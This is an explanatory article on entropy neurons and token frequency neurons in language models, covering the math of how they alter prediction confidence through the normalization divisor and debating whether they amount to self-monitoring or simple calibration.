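# Entropy neurons in language models: self-monitoring or simple calibration?

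## What is being claimed about entropy neurons?

An entropy neuron is a unit near the output end of a language model that changes how confident the model's next-word prediction is while hardly changing which word it predicts. Confidence here means only how tightly the model concentrates its probability on a few words. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, narrowed the spread of the model's probabilities by more than 3 percent but changed its average prediction error by only 0.1 percent. Average error can miss changes in individual predictions, since a better guess at one word can cancel a worse guess at another. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a more direct measure in the larger model LLaMA2 7B. They disabled final-layer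 neurons and recorded how often the model's top choice changed over 4,000 words and word-pieces of text. Disabling one group of neurons changed the model's confidence but almost never changed its top choice.

This could be described in psychological terms, as the model keeping track of how sure it is and correcting itself when it is too sure. A plainer description would be that training has installed a useful correction that represents nothing about the model, much as a rifle's sights can be set to correct for a pull to the left. Choosing between the two descriptions requires some terms from both engineering and psychology.

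### From text to probabilities

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions into the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the normalized residual vector and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

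A neuron has input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which determine what effect that has. The best-established facts about entropy neurons concern their output weights, while much of the dispute is about their input weights.

After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the residual vector. In the version called LayerNorm, this step subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. The unembedding, a large matrix, then turns the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). Softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

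$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The entropy of those probabilities measures how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so high entropy means low confidence.

Users of language models can change entropy without changing the ranking of the tokens by setting a temperature, a number by which the software divides every logit before softmax. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 (using natural logarithms). At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking is the same, but the probabilities are closer together, so the entropy rises to 1.02.

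Whether the less confident distribution is an improvement depends on calibration. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes calibration as whether answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. It distinguishes this from sensitivity, which depends on whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A forecaster who attaches 80 percent confidence to every forecast and is right four times in five has perfect calibration but no sensitivity. That forecaster need not examine any individual forecast, so good calibration is poor evidence that a system monitors its own predictions.

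Ablation is the standard test of what a component does. The experimenter replaces the component's activity, usually with its average over many texts, and checks how the output changes.

### How researchers found them

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, built a tool that draws a model's internal computation as a graph, and while browsing the graphs for GPT-2 Medium they noticed some neurons that seemed to be always active. They then tested 100 factual prompts of the type "The capital of Japan is the city of". Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons had unusually large output weights, but those weights translated into nearly uniform preferences over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons act as regularizers, or as a constant that the model adds to the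 residual stream whatever the text. They based this guess on correlations from one narrow type of prompt and ran no interventions to test it.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, independently found the same class of neuron and named it. They were comparing copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights to see which neurons recur. Training penalizes large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron with large weights probably does something important. One such neuron in the last layer, ranked fifteenth by weight size, had the most even effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. This was strange because a neuron in the last layer can affect only the output, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The neuron had kept its large weights despite the penalty, yet it seemed to have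 almost no effect on the output.

Gurnee and colleagues forced the entropy neuron's activation to a range of fixed values and did the same to 20 randomly chosen neurons for comparison. As the entropy neuron's activation rose, the divisor in the final normalization rose steeply, the rank of the correct next token stayed nearly constant, and the entropy climbed. In the previous layer, they found a neuron that writes in almost exactly the opposite direction and lowers entropy. They compared the entropy neuron's effect to raising the temperature. The comparison fits the effect on the output, but a user sets the temperature once for all tokens, whereas the neuron's activation can vary from one token to the next. The neuron could therefore be responding to something about each prediction.

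They cautioned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value shows what it can do, which may not be what it does on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation lowered the entropy.

Stolfo and colleagues then found that the neurons write into directions of the residual stream that have little effect on the unembedding's output. This increases the norm of the residual stream, which the final normalization divides by. They also recorded the neurons' activity on natural text. Later papers have made further proposals about what the neurons do. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), for instance, examines whether entropy neurons help regulate when a model copies from its context.

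### Monitoring, control and what a state is about

The philosophical side of the question depends on a distinction that Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) draw in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*. First-order representations are about the external world, while higher-order representations are about the system's own representations, for example how reliable one of them is. For a language model, the "world" is the text and what follows it, so "The next word is probably *Paris*" is first-order and "My prediction of *Paris* is shaky" is higher-order.

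A representation can concern uncertainty without being higher-order. "This sentence could continue in many ways" is about the sentence, not about the speaker's own uncertainty. A system can also have uncertainty without representing it. The distribution over the faces of a die has an entropy, as every probability distribution does, but nothing in the die represents that entropy.

A second distinction, between monitoring and control, comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide a cognitive system into an object-level, where the ordinary work goes on, and a meta-level that deals with the object-level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, it flows down and changes what the object-level is doing. A student who judges that she has not yet learned an item is monitoring, and her resulting decision to keep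 studying it is control.

Control can exist without monitoring. Nelson and Narens say that control "per se does not yield any information from the object-level", so a system that needs such information needs a separate monitoring component. They sketch a mechanism with no feedback, and a "spylike" one that has information about the system but no power over it. A heating timer is an everyday example of the first, since it turns on the heating at six every morning without measuring anything.

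In addition to monitoring and control connections between the two levels, their framework requires the meta-level to contain a model of the object-level, which monitoring keeps up to date. A neuron that changes the output distribution therefore meets, at most, the control requirement. Its effect on entropy, however large or precise, cannot meet the monitoring requirement.

The word "metacognition" does not settle the question either, because it has no clear definition for language models, according to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026). The survey describes metacognition as a loop in which a system monitors its own processing and uses the result to control it, but reports that many papers use the term when a model only revises its own answer.

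### Two readings

Most of the prediction has been computed by the time the last MLP acts. Decoding the residual stream just before that point already gives a next-token distribution, the provisional prediction. On the monitoring reading, some state inside the model represents how spread out or how trustworthy this provisional prediction is, and the entropy neurons use that state to raise or lower the final confidence. This is a claim about what information the model represents and how it is used, so it does not require that the model can report its confidence in words or that it feels anything.

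The way models are trained gives some support to the self-monitoring claim. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 0.1 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to it. A signal that tracked the model's own overconfidence would help the model avoid these mistakes, and training might well produce one.

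On the calibration reading, the same pressure produces the same neurons without any self-representation. Certain kinds of text tend to go with overconfident predictions. Training links features of those texts to less confident output, and the entropy neurons implement the link. Some boilers work this way. They are controlled by a thermometer on the outside wall, and because cold weather and cold rooms go together, they keep the house comfortable without measuring the temperature indoors. The calibration reading allows the neurons to respond differently to each token, and to do so usefully, as long as they are responding to the text.

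Entropy neurons respond to internal states of the model, but this alone isn't evidence of monitoring, because every neuron beyond the input does the same, including one that fires on the names of Canadian towns. To support the monitoring reading, the internal state would have to be *about* the model's prediction. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, relays a related worry from Morris and Plunkett that a model might contain a parallel structure that merely coincides with one of its internal states, whereas a genuine second-order structure would process that state. The two could look identical from outside for as long as the coincidence lasted.

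Gurnee and colleagues, who discovered entropy neurons, describe them in ways that support both readings. They suggest that there may be "global uncertainty directions that the model maintains" to adjust its overall confidence, and they call their finding perhaps the first documented mechanism for uncertainty quantification in language models. This sounds like self-monitoring. But they also classify these neurons as "action" mechanisms, which do something rather than represent something, and compare them to motor neurons. The two descriptions are compatible. A motor neuron moves a muscle without representing the arm, but the circuits that drive it may still use information about the arm's position. The comparison classifies entropy neurons by their output and leaves open what drives them.

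Stolfo and colleagues say they are studying how models "represent and regulate uncertainty". They describe the neurons as serving a "calibration function" and, in one case, as a hedging mechanism thatslightly raises the model's loss when it is right and greatly reduces it when it is confidently wrong. They concede that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy as a rough proxy. These phrases should not be read as a theory of self-representation, because interpretability researchers use "represent" loosely and the experiments were not designed to test such a theory.

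As far as the published literature shows, nobody defends the monitoring reading of entropy neurons in full. Some papers do claim that language models in general can monitor themselves. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, argue for a limited capacity of this sort, and *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) rests its case on whether models can report their own belief states. These arguments concern what models can report and do not depend on the existence of entropy neurons. The monitoring reading is thus a hypothesis suggested by the discoverers' vocabulary, with no advocate who has spelled out its commitments. The calibration reading has more support in how people describe the neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), for example, simply says that they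 "help calibrate the model confidence". But calling something calibration is not an argument that it represents nothing.

The disagreement comes apart into four questions:

1. **What do the neurons do to the output?** Both readings accept the same answer, so the evidence here cannot decide between them. It does fix what either has to explain, including how much of a model's confidence these neurons control.
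2. **What do they respond to?** If Katz and Belinkov's guess were right and the neurons added a constant, there would be nothing to monitor with. If their activity followed the provisional prediction even when the relevant features of the text stayed the same, the calibration reading would be in trouble.
3. **Do they, or the states that drive them, represent anything?** A fuse responds reliably to the current through it, and few people would say that it represents the current. Something beyond a reliable response has to be present, and philosophers disagree about what.
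4. **If something is represented, is it the model or the text?** This is the hardest of the four to test. In a well-trained model, "this text is hard to predict" and "my prediction is uncertain" are nearly always true together, so a state that tracks one will track the other.

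## How can a neuron change a model's confidence while barely changing its prediction?

The neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the number by which the final normalization divides the residual vector. Its effect on confidence follows from the formula for the model's output.

### Splitting the residual vector

Write $x$ for the residual vector after the last layer and $d$ for the number of its entries. The model's next-token probabilities are

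$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Two simplifications help. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is a fixed operation, so it can count as part of $W_U$. Subtracting the mean removes a single fixed direction, so $x$ can stand for a vector whose mean is already zero. The standard deviation of such a vector is its length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. LayerNorm therefore puts every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, as *Traveling Words* (2023) explains. Leaving $\beta$ aside for now, the logits are

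$$z = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\,x}{\|x\|}$$

RMSNorm, the version in the LLaMA and Gemma models, skips the mean subtraction and leads to the same formula.

Now split $x$ into two perpendicular parts, $x = v + u$. The hidden part $u$ lies in the effective null space, the set of directions that $W_U$ maps almost to zero. The visible part $v$ is everything else. Since $W_U u \approx 0$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

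$$z \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{\|v\|^2 + \|u\|^2}}\;W_U\,v$$

The visible part $v$ determines the order of the tokens and the relative sizes of the gaps between their logits. The hidden part $u$ appears only in the divisor. If a neuron lengthens $u$, all the logits shrink by the same factor, as they would at a higher temperature. Doubling the length of $x$ without changing $v$ has the same effect as a temperature of 2.

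The logits shrink when the hidden part of the residual vector makes up a larger share of its length. Normalization always produces a vector of the same length, so a larger hidden share leaves less length for the visible part. Scaling up the whole vector does not shrink them, because doubling $x$ doubles both the divisor and $W_U x$, and the two changes cancel.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and a neuron doubles the divisor. The table shows how this changes each token's probability, and the training loss if that token comes next.

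| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Loss before | Logit after | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 2.14 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 4.14 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms), but the ranking of the tokens stays the same, so a model that always outputs its top token would output A in both cases.

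Flattening the distribution lowers the average loss only if the model was overconfident. As the loss columns show, it raises the loss slightly if A comes next and lowers it much more if C does. But if the original probabilities were accurate, A would come next so much more often than C that the average loss would rise by about 0.12.

### Raising and lowering the divisor

Let $w$ be a neuron's output vector and $a$ its activation, so that the neuron adds $aw$ to the stream. The squared length of the new vector is

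$$\|x + a w\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2a\,(x\cdot w) + a^2\|w\|^2$$

If nothing in the stream lies along $w$ yet, the middle term is zero and the length grows only through the last term, which is very slow at first. Adding a perpendicular write of length 1 to a vector of length 10 gives a length of only 10.05. Doubling the length takes a write of about 17.3. A neuron that works this way needs a large output, which would explain why training kept such large weights despite the penalty on them.

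The middle term matters when the stream already has a hidden part. If the visible and hidden parts each have length 10, the whole vector has a length of about 14.1. A write of length 1 in the same direction as the hidden part now lengthens the vector by about 5 percent, ten times as much as before. An anti-entropy neuron writes in the opposite direction. A write of length 1 then shortens the vector by about 5 percent, so the divisor falls, the logits spread apart and the entropy drops.

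An anti-entropy neuron can shorten the vector only up to a point. The vector is shortest when $a = -(x\cdot w)/\|w\|^2$, where the write cancels the vector's entire component along $w$. Activation beyond that point makes the vector longer again. Whether a given write raises or lowers entropy therefore depends on what other components have already written to the stream, and can't be determined from the neuron's output weights alone.

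Real models have a substantial hidden part. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5 percent of directions that affect the logits least in LLaMA2 13B. Averaged over all tokens, the part of the residual stream in those directions stayed below 0.75 times the length of the rest. At a ratio of 0.75, the hidden part makes the whole vector 25 percent longer than the visible part alone, so an anti-entropy neuron would have a hidden part to cancel.

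Opposite pairs of neurons also make sense because GPT-2's nonlinear function can return large positive numbers but never falls below about −0.17. Each neuron can therefore push hard in only one direction, so strong pushes both ways take two neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in Gemma 2 2B, found with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the residual stream down into features whose values are never negative. Features that were active on many tokens tended to come in nearly opposite pairs, and one such pair affected output entropy from within the null space.

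By the same formula, with no other hidden part, a write of length 17.3 doubles the divisor when the visible part has length 10 but raises it by only 32 percent when the visible part has length 20. Even a neuron with a constant output, as Katz and Belinkov guessed these neurons to be, would therefore flatten some predictions much more than others. Differences in how much a neuron changes entropy from one token to the next are not evidence of self-monitoring, or of the neuron responding to anything else, because the division alone can produce them.

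### Finding the directions and the neurons

Whether a model has an effective null space is a question about its unembedding. Singular value decomposition answers it by finding $d$ perpendicular directions $r_1, \dots, r_d$ in the residual stream and a stretching factor $s_i$, called a singular value, for each. The length of the logit vector is then given by

$$\|W_U\,x\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i^2\,(r_i\cdot x)^2$$

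A direction with a singular value near zero contributes almost nothing to any logit.

Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular values of the unembedding matrix in GPT-2 Small, where $d$ is 768. Ranked from largest to smallest, the values drop sharply to almost zero at around number 755, so roughly a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the output. This is surprising because the matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 and has room to preserve every direction. Training left these few directions almost unused for direct prediction, and the model's entropy neurons write almost exclusively into them.

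Researchers look for entropy neurons with measures based on the output weights. The simplest is the length of the output vector, $\|w\|$. Another, LogitVar, measures how unevenly a neuron's output affects the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \operatorname{Var}_{t}\left(\frac{w_t\cdot w}{\|w_t\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$. The expression in brackets is the cosine similarity between that row and the neuron's output vector, which is positive if the neuron raises the token's logit and negative if it lowers it. LogitVar is the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary. It is high for a neuron that promotes years and suppresses everything else, and low for one that affects all tokens nearly alike and so has little direct effect on the probabilities.

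A third measure is the fraction of a neuron's output that falls in the null space:

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w\|}{\|w\|}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values, and Stolfo and colleagues set $k$ to 12 for GPT-2 Small. A neuron that writes only into the null space has a $\rho$ of 1. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125, the square root of 12/768.

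LogitVar and $\rho$ partly measure the same thing, since a neuron that writes mostly into the null space cannot affect any logit much. The length of a neuron's output vector is a separate property and a less reliable sign of an entropy neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* reports that neurons in Llama-3-8B with a low LogitVar and a high $\rho$ can have shorter output vectors than other neurons. This is consistent with the derivation, because the size of a write is $a\|w\|$ and a neuron with a short output vector can still write a lot if its activation is high.

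### A pair of opposite neurons in GPT-2 Medium

Gurnee and colleagues found their neuron, L23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23, counting from zero), before they had the null-space explanation. They used a version of GPT-2 Medium that Stanford researchers had trained from scratch, so the neuron numbers don't match those in OpenAI's original model. Most of the other neurons with large weights were less interesting because they only fired on the token that marks the beginning of a text.

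The output vector of L22.2882, one layer earlier, points in nearly the opposite direction. The cosine between the two vectors is −0.886, an angle of about 152 degrees. Two random vectors in this model's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the opposition is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

For their interventions, Gurnee and colleagues chose 20 comparison neurons from the last two layers. They left out neurons in the top tenth for weight size or the bottom tenth for logit variance so that the comparison neurons would be typical. Artificially raising these neurons' activations changed the divisor and the entropy far less than raising L23.945's activation did. Raising L22.2882's activation had the opposite effect to L23.945, lowering both the divisor and the entropy. A retrained GPT-2 Small contained another pair of neurons with opposite effects,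 which were even stronger.

Raising the divisor increased the loss if the model was initially underconfident and reduced it if the model was overconfident, which fits the worked example above.

L22.2882 is harder to interpret than its partner because it is not in the last layer. Its output can affect the attention heads and neurons of layer 23, so some of its effect on entropy might come through them. Stolfo and colleagues restricted their experiments to the last layer to rule out such interactions.

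### Where the comparison with temperature fails

If the neuron worked exactly like a temperature setting, a larger divisor could never lower the entropy. For logits $z$ divided by a temperature $T$, the rate of change of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_p(z)}{T^3}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_p(z)$ is the variance of the logits, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the entropy can only rise or stay the same. The cases in which Gurnee and colleagues saw it fall as the activation rose, which led them to suspect a more complicated mechanism, must come from a departure from this ideal.

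The expansion of $\|x + aw\|^2$ implies that an "entropy" neuron can sometimes lower entropy. On tokens where the stream has a hidden part pointing against $w$, a moderate activation of the neuron shortens the vector, which lowers the divisor and therefore the entropy. Such cases would be compatible with the mechanism, but they show that the neuron's name describes only its usual effect.

Another departure comes from $\beta$, the bias vector that LayerNorm adds after dividing. With $\beta$ restored, the logits are

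$$z = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\,x}{\|x\|} + b$$

where $b$ is the fixed set of logits that $\beta$ produces by itself. Only the first term shrinks as the divisor grows, so the logits approach $b$, whereas a very high temperature would bring them all to zero. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes the geometry: normalized vectors lie on a sphere, and the unembedding stretches that sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse of possible logits. The bias moves the center of the ellipse away from zero, and a neuron that enlarges the hidden part pulls the logits toward this displaced center.

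The bias can change the ranking as well as the entropy. For example, if the first term gives two tokens 0 and 3 and the bias adds 2 and 0, their logits are 2 and 3, and the second token leads with a probability of 0.73. Doubling the divisor halves the first term, so the logits become 2 and 1.5 and the first token leads with 0.62. Doubling it again gives logits of 2 and 0.75. The first token's probability rises to 0.78 and the entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.53 nats, even though the divisor increased. These numbers were chosen to make the effect large, and the near-constant ranks in the experiments suggest that it is usually small in practice. The LLaMA models don't have this complication because they use RMSNorm, which has no bias term.

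The null space is also only approximate. The smallest singular values in GPT-2 Small are close to zero but not exactly zero, and the entropy neurons write a little of their output outside the null space. This output therefore shifts some logits slightly more than others, which can change the top prediction when two tokens are nearly tied.

The null space has a sharper boundary in some models than in others. In LLaMA2 13B, Cancedda found one very large singular value followed by a long tail that declines only at the end. Cancedda chose to set the cut-off at 5 percent, or 256 of the 5,120 directions.

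These directions also help models handle excess attention. Attention heads have to distribute a fixed amount of attention even when they have nothing to contribute, and they often send the excess to the first token of the text. Cancedda found that an early MLP in LLaMA2 13B draws this excess to the first token by giving it a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the low-influence directions. This appeared to be the main function of those directions in the model. A large component in these directions is therefore not, by itself, a sign that the model is regulating its confidence.

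### Testing whether the effect runs through the divisor

Forcing a neuron's activation up makes the divisor and the entropy rise together, but this doesn't show how much of the neuron's ordinary effect depends on the divisor. To measure that, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons with the divisor free to change and again with it frozen.

Let $n$ be the neuron's activation on a given token and $\bar{n}$ its average over many texts. Mean ablation replaces the residual vector $x$ with

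$$x' = x + (\bar{n} - n)\,w$$

Write $L(x, \sigma)$ for the model's loss when it divides the residual vector $x$ by $\sigma$. The total effect of the neuron lets the divisor respond to the ablation, while the direct effect keeps the divisor from the original run:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x, \sigma_x) - L(x', \sigma_{x'})\big| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x, \sigma_x) - L(x', \sigma_x)\big|$$

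Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the normalization. If freezing the divisor reduces the effect to a fifth of its original size, the share is 0.8.

Both formulas take the absolute value of each change before averaging. Otherwise, increases in loss on correct predictions would partly cancel decreases on wrong ones, and a neuron that strongly affects confidence could look unimportant. Such cancellation may explain why disabling three neurons changed the entropy far more than the average loss in the GPT-2 Medium experiment in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

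Because the share uses absolute values, it is not a strict decomposition. On some tokens, the direct effect and the effect through the divisor can have opposite signs. The direct effect can then exceed the total, which makes the share negative. Stolfo and colleagues wanted to pick out neurons whose direct effect is small. They chose this ratio over the size of the indirect effect because a neuron with large weights that boosts one particular token would also change the divisor a great deal.

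The test used GPT-2 Small and 25,600 tokens of web text to compare six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. By the paper's estimate, about 80 percent of the effect runs through the normalization in this model.

The small direct effect was to be expected, because the six neurons were chosen for having little influence on the logits. But that selection did not guarantee a larger total effect. Neurons with large weights and no direct influence could have been useless, and the experiment shows that these six are not. The pattern also held across the last layer, where the neurons with the highest $\rho$ had the largest share of their effect through the normalization.

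*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* goes further, replacing the changing divisor in every normalization step of GPT-2 Medium with a constant and briefly retraining the model to compensate. The same three entropy neurons still stood out for their large weights and low LogitVar, and they still wrote mainly into the null space, but mean-ablating them no longer changed the loss or entropy. In a control model that was retrained for the same amount but kept its normalization, ablation still had an effect, though a weaker one than in the original model. Because retraining altered the whole model, this test is less clean than freezing one number in one step. But the two tests have different weaknesses, and their results support the same mechanism. The second test also shows that a neuron can have all the typical weights of an entropy neuron without affecting the loss or entropy,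 so weights alone cannot establish that a neuron regulates confidence.

To estimate what a component contributes, interpretability researchers often multiply its output by the unembedding and treat the divisor as fixed. This shortcut would have missed the entropy neurons' effect on confidence, because it leaves out any effect a component has by changing the divisor. It also causes errors for other components. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that the shortcut misjudged the effect on the correct token's logit by an average of 49 percent of the typical effect.

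The ablation results also count against Katz and Belinkov's guess that these neurons add a constant. Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average, so ablating a neuron that always fired at the same level would change nothing. Ablating the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium did change the output, so their activations must vary enough from token to token to affect it.

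## How general is this mechanism, and does anything else set confidence?

The estimate that about 80 percent of the neurons' effect runs through the normalization comes from one model, GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues ran the same test on other model families and found a similar share in Meta's LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. The share was only 30 to 40 percent in Google's Gemma 2B and in Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. All of these models had a small group of last-layer neurons that write mainly into the null space.

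So in Pythia and Gemma, more than half of the effect remains when the divisor is held fixed. The neurons must be raising some logits relative to others, as ordinary neurons do, so the comparison with temperature fits these models less well than it fits GPT-2.

Size does not explain the difference, since Gemma 2B is between GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B in size but has a much lower share than either. The type of normalization does not explain it either, since GPT-2 and Pythia both use LayerNorm, and LLaMA2 and Gemma both use RMSNorm.

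A possible cause is dropout, which randomly sets entries of a vector to zero during training so that the model cannot depend on any one of them. This favors models that store the same information in several places. If two entries of the residual vector hold copies of the same quantity, the unembedding can use their sum and ignore their difference. A neuron that writes to the difference then lengthens the vector without changing the logits.

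Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training had applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding of the dropout version had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. Dropout seems to produce a more pronounced null space. Stolfo and colleagues hypothesize that it also leads entropy neurons to act more through the normalization, but the comparison covered only the unembedding and did not show this.

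### Token frequency as a second route

A model can also become less confident by relying more on the unigram distribution, which is how often each token occurs overall in a body of text. With no context, "the" is a better guess for the next word than "therapy".

Stolfo and colleagues looked for this behavior in Pythia 410M, because they could count the tokens in its training data. They measured how far the model's output $p$ was from the unigram distribution $p_{\text{freq}}$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

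$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{freq}}\,\|\,p) = \sum_i p_{\text{freq},i}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{freq},i}}{p_i}$$

Over 10,000 tokens, the model's predictions tended to diverge less from the unigram distribution when their entropy was higher, that is, when the model was less confident.

A neuron can produce such a shift by adding a multiple of the tokens' log frequencies to the logits, which multiplies each token's probability by a power of its frequency. Suppose three tokens make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of all text, and a model currently gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Adding the log frequencies once changes these to 0.41, 0.12 and 0.47. A temperature of 2 would instead give 0.21, 0.21 and 0.59, keeping the first two tokens equally likely. Adding a slightly larger multiple of the log frequencies would make the most common token the model's top choice, a change that rescaling the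 logits alone cannot produce.

To find neurons that work this way, Stolfo and colleagues used a variant of the frozen-divisor test. Let $v$ be the vector of log frequencies with its mean subtracted, $l$ the original logits and $l'$ the logits after ablating a neuron. They restored the component of the logits along $v$ to its original size:

$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l\cdot v) - (l'\cdot v)}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

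If the ablation changes the loss much less after this correction, the neuron acts largely through token frequency. Such neurons, called token frequency neurons, appear in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, the frequency direction accounted for about 60 percent of the effect of the clearest examples.

The importance of token frequency neurons relative to entropy neurons varies between models. In both Pythia models, ablating token frequency neurons changed the distance to the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did, whereas in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a significantly larger effect. Pythia may therefore rely more on token frequency and GPT-2 more on the divisor, but two model families are too few to establish a pattern.

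Neuron 23.417 is one of the token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. Higher activation brings the output closer to the unigram distribution and lowers the model's confidence, even though the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

Subtracting the log frequencies can make the distribution both flatter and closer to the token frequencies if the model has given the most common token more probability than its frequency. Suppose the model gives the same three tokens, whose frequencies are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Subtracting the log frequencies once changes these probabilities to 0.66, 0.18 and 0.15.

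The effect of neuron 23.417 also depends on the text. When the input repeated an earlier passage word for word, ablating the neuron made the model less confident, so the neuron had been raising its confidence. As with entropy neurons, a token frequency neuron's output weights alone don't determine its effect on entropy.

### A frequency direction in larger models

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that token frequency neurons reflect something simpler, a single direction $d$ in the residual stream for which $\operatorname{softmax}(W_U d)$ reproduces the unigram distribution, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. They computed $d$ from the weights and token counts with one linear regression, without running the model. They found a close match in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models ranging from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters. In Pythia, whose developers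 released checkpoints from throughout training, the direction was absent at the start and appeared within a few thousand steps.

They then split the normalized residual vector $y$ into a multiple of $d$ and a perpendicular remainder, $y = \lambda d + y_{\text{context}}$. The model's probabilities become

$$p_i \;\propto\; p_{\text{freq},i}^{\,\lambda}\; e^{(W_U\,y_{\text{context}})_i}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the weight of the unigram distribution in the prediction. Token frequency has its full weight when $\lambda$ is 1 and no weight when it is 0. When $\lambda$ is negative, the model suppresses common tokens.

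Liu and colleagues measured $\lambda$ at every position in 200 passages from Wikipedia. It started high and fell as the passage went on. Shuffling the words kept it high, and splicing in a different article partway made it jump and then fall again. The amount of text alone therefore cannot explain the fall, which seems to depend on how much the text reveals about what comes next.

On their account, a component changes a model's reliance on token frequency exactly to the extent that it writes along $d$. This leaves out the normalization. Since $y$ is the vector after division, a neuron that doubles the divisor halves $\lambda$ (apart from the effect of LayerNorm's bias) even if it writes nothing along $d$. It also halves the contribution of the context. An entropy neuron can therefore reduce the influence of token frequency while making the model less confident, whereas a typical push toward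 the unigram distribution increases that influence. Liu and colleagues did not test entropy neurons.

In Llama-3.1-70B, $\lambda$ fell below zero once the model had enough context. The model was then suppressing common tokens, as neuron 23.417 does in Pythia 410M, but with ample context. Suppressing common tokens can therefore accompany either low or high confidence, depending on what the rest of the model predicts.

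Lowering $\lambda$ also improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on grade-school mathematics problems, while raising $\lambda$ or making similar changes in random directions reduced the score. The frequency direction therefore affects a model's answers as well as its confidence.

### What happens to confidence without normalization

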